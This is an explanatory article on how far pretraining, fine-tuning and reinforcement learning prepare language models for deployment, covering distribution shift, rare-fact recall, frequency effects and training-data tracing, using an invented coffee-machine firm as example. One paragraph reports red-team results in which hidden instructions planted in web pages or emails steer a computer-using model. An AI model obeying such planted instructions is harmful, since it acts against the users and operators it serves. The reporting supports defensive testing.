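# How far training prepares a language model for the situations it meets in use, and what it must learn from context

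## What does it mean for training to anticipate a situation?

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces. After release, people bring the model requests that its developers never saw, which may involve yesterday's news, a company's private returns policy, or a spreadsheet in a layout that its owner made up. The model answers each request using what training left in its weights and the text it is given. How much each can contribute matters in practice, because a model can answer fluently even in a situation that nothing prepared it for.

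### How developers make a model

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model works through an enormous body of text and at every point gives a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity that pretraining maximises as

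$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $D$ is the body of text, $x$ one document in it, $x_t$ the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ the probability that the model gives when its weights are $\theta$. The formula contains no term for helpfulness or truth.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then given "mid-training" on about 100 billion tokens of scientific and reasoning text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly. Given a question, it may continue with another question, as if the text were an exam paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally not yet suited to specific practical applications.

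Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it example requests with good responses. The objective is still the sum of log probabilities, but only over the response tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes rewards that follow human preferences from rewards that follow a checkable result, such as a correct sum or working code.

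Another company often does the last step. The same report gives the example of a firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model. Wexcombe, for instance, is an invented firm that sells coffee machines by post. It answers customers with a model rented from a large developer that has never heard of Wexcombe.

### Fixed weights and the context window

A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so a Wexcombe customer who tells the assistant that it got something wrong doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, explains why developers keep the weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If every chat changed the weights, malicious users could train the model to be abusive. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that earlier safety tests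 may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release.

Providers update their models centrally and in batches, every few weeks or months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). *Real-time RL for Composer*, from the code editor company Cursor, describes training a coding model on user interactions and producing a new version about every five hours. Even at that pace, the weights don't change between versions.

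Everything else has to reach the model through its context, meaning all that it can read while it produces a response. *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists what the context contains: the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), every message so far, documents and images, tool definitions, tool results, and the response itself. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. That is only about one seven-millionth of the text in Instella-MoE's pretraining. Anthropic also reports that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, so a fuller window is not always better.

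At Wexcombe, the context window holds the firm's instructions, its returns policy, a product manual, the definition of a tool that looks up orders, and whatever the customer has typed. The harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, controls what stays there. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness can have the model write a summary and continue from that. It can also save a note on Tuesday and insert it at the start of Thursday's conversation. The assistant then seems to remember the customer because the harness has put earlier text back in the window, though the model's weights have not changed.

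### The training distribution and the deployment distribution

The training distribution, $P$, is the mix of situations in the data a model trained on, with their frequencies. The deployment distribution, $Q$, is the mix the model meets in use. Limescale and late parcels are common in Wexcombe's $Q$, while a law firm that rents the same model has a very different $Q$.

The single symbol $P$ stands for several mixes of data, which a model trains on in turn before release. Pretraining uses by far the most tokens. Instella-MoE's mid-training, for example, used about 1.4 per cent as many tokens as its pretraining. But a stage's influence on behaviour is not proportional to its token count, since a comparatively small amount of post-training can turn a base model into an assistant.

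Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains why it causes trouble. Training minimises the average error on a sample from $P$. If the sample is large and $Q$ is the same as $P$, a low average error in training means a low average error in use. If $Q$ differs, that inference isn't justified. Some shifts begin when the data is collected. For example, people assembling a set of handwriting samples may throw out illegible characters, which real writers often produce. Other shifts develop over time, as when a changing climate and new energy sources make a model that predicts electricity demand less accurate.

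The support of a distribution is the set of situations to which it gives a probability above zero. (The word has nothing to do with customer support.) Suppose that the right answers stay the same and only the frequencies change. As long as $Q$ stays within the support of $P$, the expected error in use is a reweighted version of the error in training,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,L\right]$$

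where $L$ is the error in situation $x$. A developer who knew $Q$ could then correct the mismatch by giving more weight to examples that are rare in training and common in use. Where $P(x)$ is zero the formula breaks down. The data hold no examples to weight up, and the model can only extrapolate.

For text, exact support is a poor yardstick. Almost any message longer than a few lines is a string that has never occurred before, so on a strict reading nearly all of $Q$ lies outside. Coverage, the share of $Q$ that resembles something in the training data, is more useful. With $D$ now standing for all the training data, a measure of distance $d$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, one can write it as

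$$C_\varepsilon=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\Big[\min_{x'\in D} d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\Big]$$

A coverage figure means little without the choice of $d$ and $\varepsilon$, which determines how much resemblance counts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The problems were new that year, so coverage was presumably close to zero if we compare individual problems, but it was high if we compare genres, since old competition problems are easy to find.

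A shift can change which inputs arrive or which answer is right. Tamang and colleagues call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift, where $P(x)\neq Q(x)$ but $P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$. In January Wexcombe hears from many people who got a machine as a present and have no receipt. Their messages differ from December's, but the right reply to any given message is the same. In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)$. On 1 March Wexcombe cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, and the question "Can I still send it back after three weeks?" now has the opposite answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the term "concept drift" only for cases where the inputs stay the same, while Tamang and colleagues allow them to change too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds label shift, in which the answers change in frequency but the inputs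 that go with each answer look as before. A faulty batch of pumps would cause label shift if far more customers needed a new pump but described the fault just as earlier customers had.

For a language model, whether the March change is a concept shift depends on what counts as the input $x$. If $x$ is only the customer's question, the change is a concept shift, and the model can't detect it from the question, however well it reads. If $x$ also includes the returns policy in the context window, the correct behaviour in both February and March is to answer from that policy. By putting the new policy in the window, Wexcombe turns a change in the right answer into a change in the input, though the model may still fail to follow the policy.

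### Covered, anticipated, handled

People who say that training "prepared" a model for a situation may mean that the training data covered it (contained something similar), that developers anticipated it (foresaw it and trained for it), or that the model handles it (does the right thing).

Each claim needs its own evidence. Checking coverage requires examining the training data, which outsiders can rarely do for commercial models. The evidence for anticipation is what the developers wrote and built beforehand. Only the claim that a model handles a situation requires testing the model.

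Pretraining covers many situations that nobody anticipated. Anthropic writes in its lesson on context that nobody set out to build an encyclopedia, and that the facts models can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text. An old forum thread about a coffee machine that trips the fuse box covers one of Wexcombe's enquiries, although no developer thought about fuse boxes. Developers can also anticipate a type of situation without knowing its content. They cannot foresee Wexcombe's returns policy, but they can expect firms to have policies and train the model on invented firms with invented policies.

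Models can fail at things their training data covered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. The answer is a coffee bean, but a system without step-by-step reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified this line by line. A gap in the data seems unlikely to explain the error, because riddles and coffee are both common on the web and a system that reasoned first got the answer right, though the two systems may have differed in other ways.

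A model can also fail in situations its developer anticipated. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user tries over several messages to get the model to break the rules on elections. The model responded appropriately throughout 99 per cent of conversations through Anthropic's interface for developers and 98 per cent on claude.ai, compared with 93 and 87 per cent for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. The summary covers testing more than training, but a developer that has written rules and a dedicated test for a situation has plainly anticipated it. Failures were more common with hidden instructions, where an attacker plants commands in a web page or an email that the model reads. When Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 24.4 per cent of the time.

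A model can succeed in ordinary situations that its training data did not cover. No training data contain the tracking number that a courier generated this morning, but a model can find it in the order record and copy it correctly, using a skill it learned in training.

### Six kinds of novelty

A customer writes that her machine is "greetin" (Scots for "weeping") all over the worktop. The wording may be new to the model, but the problem is an ordinary leak. Nothing in the context window explains the word, so the model has to generalise from its training to understand it.

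A model also relies mainly on training to combine known skills in new ways. Suppose a customer asks for a letter to his insurer, in Portuguese, that gives his refund in euros and shows the Irish sales tax separately. The training data surely include currency calculations, letters to insurers and a great deal of Portuguese, though perhaps never all in one request. The context supplies the figures and the instructions, but the model has to combine the skills itself.

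A model must get private or recent facts from its context. It cannot work out where parcel 40417 is by generalising from its training data, so either the harness must put the order record in the context window or the model must call a tool to fetch it. The same applies to public facts that emerge after the training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of that model's training data, 1 September 2026 as its release date, and 1 September 2027 as the earliest date for its retirement. By then the model's newest training data will be at least fourteen months old, and if a manufacturer recalls a kettle after that data ends, the model can learn of the recall only from its context. Training still needs to teach the model to look up such facts or admit that it doesn't know them.

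When a rule contradicts the training data, it is harder to separate what the model needs from training and what it needs from context. Household advice across the web recommends vinegar for removing limescale, but vinegar ruins a seal in Wexcombe's machines, and the firm's instructions forbid it. The model has to get the rule from the context, and its training must have made it tend to follow such rules over familiar advice. Ample coverage in training may even do harm here, because the more often the training data recommended vinegar, the more strongly the model will tend to recommend it despite one line of instructions.

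Wexcombe's engineers have also invented a notation for faults. The machine displays a string of digits and letters in which each letter cancels the digit before it, and the remaining digits identify the faulty part. For example, 47K2 means part 42. This task has an unfamiliar structure. The context window may contain the rule itself or only a dozen solved examples from which the model must work it out. Either way, the model has to get the content from the context and rely on generalisation from its training to carry out a procedure it never practised.

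Finally, in June, Wexcombe connects the assistant to its payments system and lets it refund up to £150 without asking anyone. The context must state that the tool exists, what inputs it takes and what the limit is. The assistant must rely largely on its training, helped by whatever the policy says, to judge when a refund is due or when a customer is lying. The right response to "I want my money back" also changes. It used to be a referral to a colleague, but now it may be a refund, so a mistake costs Wexcombe money directly.

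One conversation can mix several of these, and what counts as new depends on the version of the model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. A phrase that was new to one version may therefore be in the next version's training data, but the next version will still have to learn from context where this morning's parcel is.

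## How much of what users ask for does pretraining cover?

### Why predicting text covers so much

To predict the next token well, a model has to learn whatever that token depends on. Completing "The capital of Portugal is" requires a fact, continuing a worked sum requires arithmetic, and predicting the second half of a bilingual leaflet requires translation. The model can learn all of these without anyone labeling them as separate subjects. The web also contains many requests that other people have answered, so pretraining includes examples of much of what users later ask for.

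New text also consists largely of short phrases that have been written before, combined in new ways. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used a search index to compare new documents with a collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing from the collection anything that overlapped heavily with those documents. At each point in a new document, it looked for the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurred in the collection. The median run was six tokens, and the text that followed the run in the collection predicted the next token correctly 47 per cent of the time.

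Single words are covered almost completely. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained small models from scratch on four public collections and gave them standard tests. All four collections contained nearly every word in the tests, but in different proportions. The researchers measured the mismatch as

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P)=-\sum_{w}Q(w)\log P(w)$$

where $Q(w)$ is the share of the test's words that are $w$, and $P(w)$ is the same share in the training text. The value is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in training. For their largest models, it ranked three of the collections in the same order as accuracy did on all eight tests they plotted. They then selected documents from one collection so as to lower the mismatch with seven chosen tests, and kept the amount of training fixed. Accuracy on those tests rose by about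 14 percentage points for each bit of reduction, while accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. So even where everything lies within the support of the training data, the frequencies still matter.

Models probably learn common facts better than rare ones because the pretraining objective is a sum over every token in the training text. A fact stated in ten thousand documents adds to that sum five thousand times as often as a fact stated in two. The same weights have to fit all of this text, and a small improvement on common material raises the total more than a large improvement on rare material.

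### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy on factual questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. The "long tail" is the huge number of facts that each appear only a few times. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these documents in 2.1 terabytes of text using software that matches names to encyclopedia entries. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of quiz questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55 per cent when there were ten thousand.

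The counts of relevant documents are rough. When the researchers read 300 of the documents counted as relevant, a third contained the answer and another 27 per cent contained something useful. A more serious worry is that questions about obscure things may be harder in themselves, but people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on those that had had few, most of which the first model got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the documents themselves improved accuracy.

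Adding more web text seemed unlikely to help much, because facts that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others too (rank correlations ran from 0.87 to 0.97). Larger models did better, but the researchers extrapolated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion weights to answer rare questions well.

That forecast now looks too gloomy about what models store. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated storing a fact from being able to produce it. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact comes and had it supply the rest, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction: where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its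 first gig there? If $g(q)$ is the share of correct responses to question $q$, their definitions for a fact $f$ are

$$\text{encoded: }\exists\,q\in\mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q)>0.5\qquad\text{known: }\forall\,q\in Q_f,\ g(q)>0.5$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ holds the two storage tests and $Q_f$ the four questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet when they had to answer at once, such models failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent, and they still failed on 11 to 12 per cent when they could write out reasoning first.

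Most of the failures were on less popular facts. The table below shows the figures for Gemini 3 Pro. Its last row adds the reported gains to the row above it.

| | Least-read fifth of pages | Most-read fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled at once, of those encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled after reasoning, of those encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are in the weights but hard to retrieve. However, a fact counts as "encoded" if the model succeeds once out of two tries, but as "known" only if it succeeds four times out of four. A fact that the model had learned only weakly would pass the first test and fail the second, so the results are about equally consistent with the older view that rare facts are learned less well. Page views are also only a proxy for how often a fact appears in training, and even the subject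 of a little-read Wikipedia page is far better known than most of what a business needs, such as the part numbers for a Wexcombe coffee machine, which are not on Wikipedia.

Some other recent models show the same unevenness. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares what models produce about 600 entities of varying popularity, measured by the number of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 produced 34 per cent of the reference facts about the least popular group and 47 per cent of those about the most popular, and DeepSeek V3.2 had nearly identical figures. Llama 4 Scout produced about 9 per cent regardless of popularity. However, 69 per cent of what GPT-5.4 produced about obscure entities was right, compared with 62 per cent for popular ones.

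Reasoning helps much less when the model hasn't encoded the fact. In tests of reasoning models by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts the models had first missed, but at most a fifth of those they had not encoded. The practical remedy for such facts is to supply a document. In *Think Before You Link* (2026), which tests how well small models match names in a text to the right database entry, a plain keyword search raised accuracy on several groups of rare entities by 8 to 13 points.

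### Familiar numbers and familiar tasks

It is unsurprising that memorising facts takes repetition. Arithmetic ought to be different, since the method for 23 × 18 is the same as for 24 × 18 and a model that has the method should do equally well on both. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, checked this with GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-weight model whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text and calculated a performance gap,

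$$\Delta=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{most frequent 10\%})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{least frequent 10\%})$$

With two worked examples in its context, the model got 35.9 per cent of multiplications right on average, and the gap between common and rare numbers was 77.6 points. For addition, the average was 88.2 per cent and the gap 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers each occur millions of times in the training text. Sixteen worked examples narrowed the multiplication gap only to 73.3 points. The gap almost vanished for converting decades to years, where the model only has to add a zero.

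The result is a correlation, and frequent numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Unlike Kandpal and colleagues, Razeghi and colleagues didn't retrain a model to rule out this explanation. Still, a model that had learned to multiply in general would be unlikely to show a gap of nearly 80 points.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training objective to predict where language models would fail. They expected a system trained to predict web text to do better on tasks that are common in that text, and on answers that are themselves likely strings of words, even when a task has exactly one right answer and likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a message in which every letter has been moved along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is over a hundred times more common on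 the web than a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but when the same message was in the 12-place cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The wrong answer is a good English sentence, which makes the error hard to spot. The probability of the correct answer had an even larger effect. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. It reversed 97 per cent of word lists correctly when the answer was probable and 53 per cent when it was improbable.

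A year later the same five researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. The difference between common and rare versions of a task largely disappeared (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). This was also true of a pair of linear functions, one of them the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is the closest later check here on the arithmetic result. But high scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview did substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. For acronyms it scored almost 100 per cent on both the common and the rare version, but used far more tokens on the rare one. It was also still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable,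 with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable.

o1-preview is two years old, and current models may well decode these ciphers without error. So the exact figures matter less now than the pattern, in which reasoning reduces the frequency effect and the remainder shows up on hard cases or as extra work. The 2026 results on Wikipedia facts have the same pattern. For multiplication nobody can say so with confidence, since a proper repeat on a current model would need counts from its training data, or a good substitute for them.

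### Reusing procedures and combining skills

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that models do more than look up answers. If so, these frequency effects are only part of the explanation, and pretraining covers more than what somebody had already written down. The paper examined which pretraining documents had made the answers of two models more likely. Both models came from the company Cohere, and they had 7 and 35 billion weights.

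The direct way to find out would be to remove one document, train again and compare, which is hopeless for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the outcome instead:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$ is the training loss on document $x$, $f$ is the log probability the model gives its answer, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The expression estimates how much $f$ would change if $x$ counted for slightly more in training. The researchers needed $H$ to work out how the weights would move, but it is far too big to compute for a model of this size, so they approximated it.

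For each model, the study scored 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. For the 7-billion-weight model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the time for mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The answers to many arithmetic steps did appear elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but those documents were not especially influential.

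The text that influenced the mathematical answers showed the method. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with other slope questions, even when the numbers differed. For all twenty slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included a formula or code for calculating a slope. Factual questions mostly had no influential documents in common.

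Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead have copied their reasoning from rare documents that the sample of 5 million missed. They think this unlikely for sums as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, and it does seem strained. The study's more important limits are that it covers only three kinds of school mathematics, which the models already did well, and leaves out post-training data.

This is also consistent with the work on frequency, because a procedure can itself be common or rare in training. The web has plenty of code for finding a slope but very few worked examples of decoding a 12-place cipher, so a model could reuse the slope method on any pair of points and still be unreliable at decoding the cipher.

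Reuse matters because no training set could contain every combination of skills. A thousand skills make about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. The Portuguese letter to the insurer is one such combination of familiar parts.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tests how well pretraining must cover the parts of a problem, using problems graded by the number of operations they take. With some pretraining on problems of 7 to 10 operations (a 20 per cent share in one case), later reinforcement learning raised success on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. Success here means solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, a much looser standard than users would apply. When pretraining had already covered a large share of the medium-difficulty problems, reinforcement learning added little. So models can learn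 to solve problems that take more operations than those they saw in pretraining, at least on problems of this kind, but they need some earlier exposure to the components.

### Tracing an output to training text

Influence functions take a lot of compute and are approximate. If a model's training data are public, a researcher can do a simpler check by searching the data for the words of an output.

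Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so Infini-gram, the index that Liu, Min and colleagues built, sorts the positions in the text in advance. For example, the words in "the machine leaks when the machine heats" can be numbered from 1 to 7, and these positions sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each one. The order is 7, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, which puts the two places where "the machine" begins, 5 and 1, next to each other. Sorting groups the matches for any other phrase in the same way, so the program only has to find the first and last match in the list. It can do this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues report that a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

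*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to trace whole responses from the OLMo family of models to their training data, which the Allen Institute for AI has published. The data for one of these models contain 3.2 billion documents, including the post-training examples. The tool works in five steps.

1. It finds every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and that cannot be made longer. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
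2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To rank them it multiplies together the frequencies of their tokens, so long stretches with unusual words come first. A typical response of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. For each of these it fetches up to ten training documents.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's request and the response.

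This takes about four and a half seconds. In one case, OLMo correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the tool found a line from the model's solution in the post-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210.

A match like this proves that the model trained on that line, but not that the line produced the answer, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against that inference. The model may have learned the calculation from many similar examples. To show cause, a researcher has to retrain the model without the documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, or estimate the effect of doing so. Short matches are even weaker evidence, because at half of the positions in an unrelated new document, at least the previous six tokens also occur in sequence in a large collection of text.

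In most cases, the absence of a match is even weaker evidence. The training data may lack those exact words but contain the same content in a paraphrase or another language. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English questions in influential documents written in Spanish or Portuguese. Names are the exception. If "Wexcombe" appears nowhere in the training data, the model has almost certainly learned nothing about Wexcombe from that data.

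Tracing is also relevant to how far test scores can be trusted. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memory, and Ruis and colleagues cite several studies that found a large share of leaked material in common tests. The usual defence is to find and delete long overlaps, but this misses reworded questions, which can also raise scores. It is also unclear what should count as a leak, because, as Liu, Min and colleagues point out, an identical sentence in the test and the training data may be a quotation that would also turn up in ordinary use. The AIME line, for example, might appear in any textbook on the subject. Some researchers avoid the problem by building tests from newly invented material.

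### Facts near the cut-off date

Developers usually publish a cut-off date for a model's training data, which include nothing written after it. The date is a poor guide to how well the model knows the months just before it, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, in encyclopedia articles, forum arguments and passing mentions, and the training data lack whatever they write after the cut-off.

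Suppose an event prompts a hundred web pages a month. The training data could include 3,600 of them if the event happened three years before the cut-off, but at most a hundred if it happened one month before. Interest usually peaks early, which narrows this difference, but delays in crawling and filtering the web widen it. BLOOM's accuracy depended steeply on document counts, so we should expect a model's knowledge of the last few months before its cut-off to be patchy.

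*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) supports this indirectly. It examines small open models during extra pretraining on documents with updated facts. How often an entity had appeared in the original pretraining was the best predictor of whether a model ever learned the new facts about it. Models learned facts about frequent entities for a while and then lost them. They learned almost nothing about rare entities, and nothing at all about some of them. A single continuous pretraining run may behave differently, but the finding suggests that new facts about obscure things are hard to learn both because few documents cover the change and because few covered the thing before it.

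A model can also repeat an old fact when its training data include a newer one, because many more pages state the old fact. Suppose Wexcombe, a kettle manufacturer, changed its name in May 2026. Claude Fable 5.1's training data end in June, so they could include the new name, but only a few weeks of web pages would use it, compared with perhaps twenty years of pages for the old name. Wexcombe would be wise to state the new name in its assistant's instructions.

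### What outsiders cannot check

Almost all direct evidence on training data comes from open models such as BLOOM, GPT-J and OLMo, or from people with inside access. Ruis and colleagues could examine the data behind Cohere's models because several of them worked there. Frontier model developers do not publish their pretraining data, so outsiders cannot run OLMoTrace on GPT-6 Astra or count how often a fact occurs in its training data.

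If a frontier model gets an obscure fact wrong, outsiders can't tell whether the fact was missing from its training data or the model failed to learn it. When it solves a hard problem, they can't rule out that the solution was in that data. Developers sometimes report their own searches for leaked test questions, but readers can't check the results.

When a model's training data isn't public, researchers use substitutes. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from a public collection, and put the results in an appendix because they were uncertain. Calderon and colleagues reasoned that every developer probably trains on Wikipedia. Largely the same facts are common in different public collections, so such estimates are probably reasonable for well-known facts from the open web. They don't cover material that never appeared there, such as users' conversations with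 ChatGPT.

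## What do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add?

### How developers choose the situations

In pretraining, developers use most of the text they can get, but in post-training they choose the situations the model trains on. One source, which OpenAI and Cursor both use, is the requests that users have already sent. These requests reflect real use, so common problems appear often. But they go out of date, and they come from people using an older model, who may have stopped asking for things it couldn't do.

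Supervised fine-tuning also requires example responses, called demonstrations. An expert can write one for a situation that no user has raised yet, such as a customer who says his coffee machine burned him. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) quotes a blog post by Beren Millidge, who writes that developers spend billions of dollars on questions and worked answers from doctors, PhDs and other experts. A stronger model can also write the demonstrations, a method called distillation.

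Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a task and a way to score attempts. Both are simple to provide in mathematics. For office work, developers build simulated browsers, spreadsheets or inboxes, called environments, in which the model can act. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that make them. An environment for Wexcombe might contain invented orders, a returns policy and a refund tool. It might reward the model if the accounts show the correct refund and no other.

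The two methods also differ in what they can teach. Suppose that only one response to a request is right, and the model gives it probability $p$. Supervised fine-tuning on that response raises $\log p$, while RL raises the expected reward, which in this case is $p$ itself. The gradients, which determine how the weights move, are

$$\nabla_\theta \log p \quad\text{(fine-tuning)}\qquad\qquad \nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p \quad\text{(RL)}$$

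The gradients from fine-tuning on demonstrations and from RL point in the same direction, but the RL gradient is only $p$ times as large, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the right response. If the model gives that response one time in a thousand, the RL gradient is a thousandth the size. RL learns from responses the model itself produces, so it can't reward one that never comes up, whereas a demonstration supplies the right response however unlikely the model was to produce it.

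### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study what pretraining must provide for later stages to work. They use "coverage" in a different sense from the share of real use that resembles the training data. In their sense, a pretrained model has good coverage if it gives enough probability to good responses. They define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

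where $\mu$ is the distribution of requests, $\hat\pi$ is the pretrained model and $\pi$ is a standard to compare it with, such as an ideal assistant. The formula gives the share of the standard's responses that the model produces at least $N$ times too rarely, so a low value is good. If the ideal assistant gives a certain reply half the time and the model gives it once in 2,000 attempts, the ratio is 1,000. That reply counts as missing for $N=100$ but not for $N=10{,}000$.

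Chen and colleagues' proof concerns Best-of-N, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With about $N$ samples, Best-of-N falls short of the standard by roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for it to succeed. For RL, which changes the weights, they write only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that RL needs good coverage in many cases. In supervised fine-tuning, demonstrations can contain responses that the model would hardly ever have produced, so the common summary that "post-training can only amplify what pretraining made likely enough" is wrong for that method. The summary is proven for choosing among samples and plausible for most RL.

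Chen and colleagues also explain why predicting text tends to give good coverage, even when expected loss, the usual measure of prediction, is high. Suppose one reply in 5,000 contains a certain phrase, and a training set of 1,000 replies happens not to include it. A model that fits this data exactly gives the phrase probability zero. Its expected loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it misses only one reply in 5,000. In an experiment with graph problems, average loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. A developer who picks the version with the lowest loss may therefore pick a worse starting point for RL.

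### Counting successes in many attempts

To find out whether a solution is within a model's reach, researchers sample many responses to the same problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If each response has probability $p$ of being correct, the chance of solving a given problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each sample is correct with probability $p=0.001$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k=1{,}000$ independent samples is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$. A user who asks only once will almost certainly get a wrong answer.

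RL works with much smaller samples. GRPO, the algorithm that most of the studies below use, draws a group of $G$ responses to each problem, gives each response $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and compares it with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one response in eight is correct, its $\hat A_i$ is about 2.6 and the others' are about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). At $p=0.001$, this happens in more than 99% of groups.

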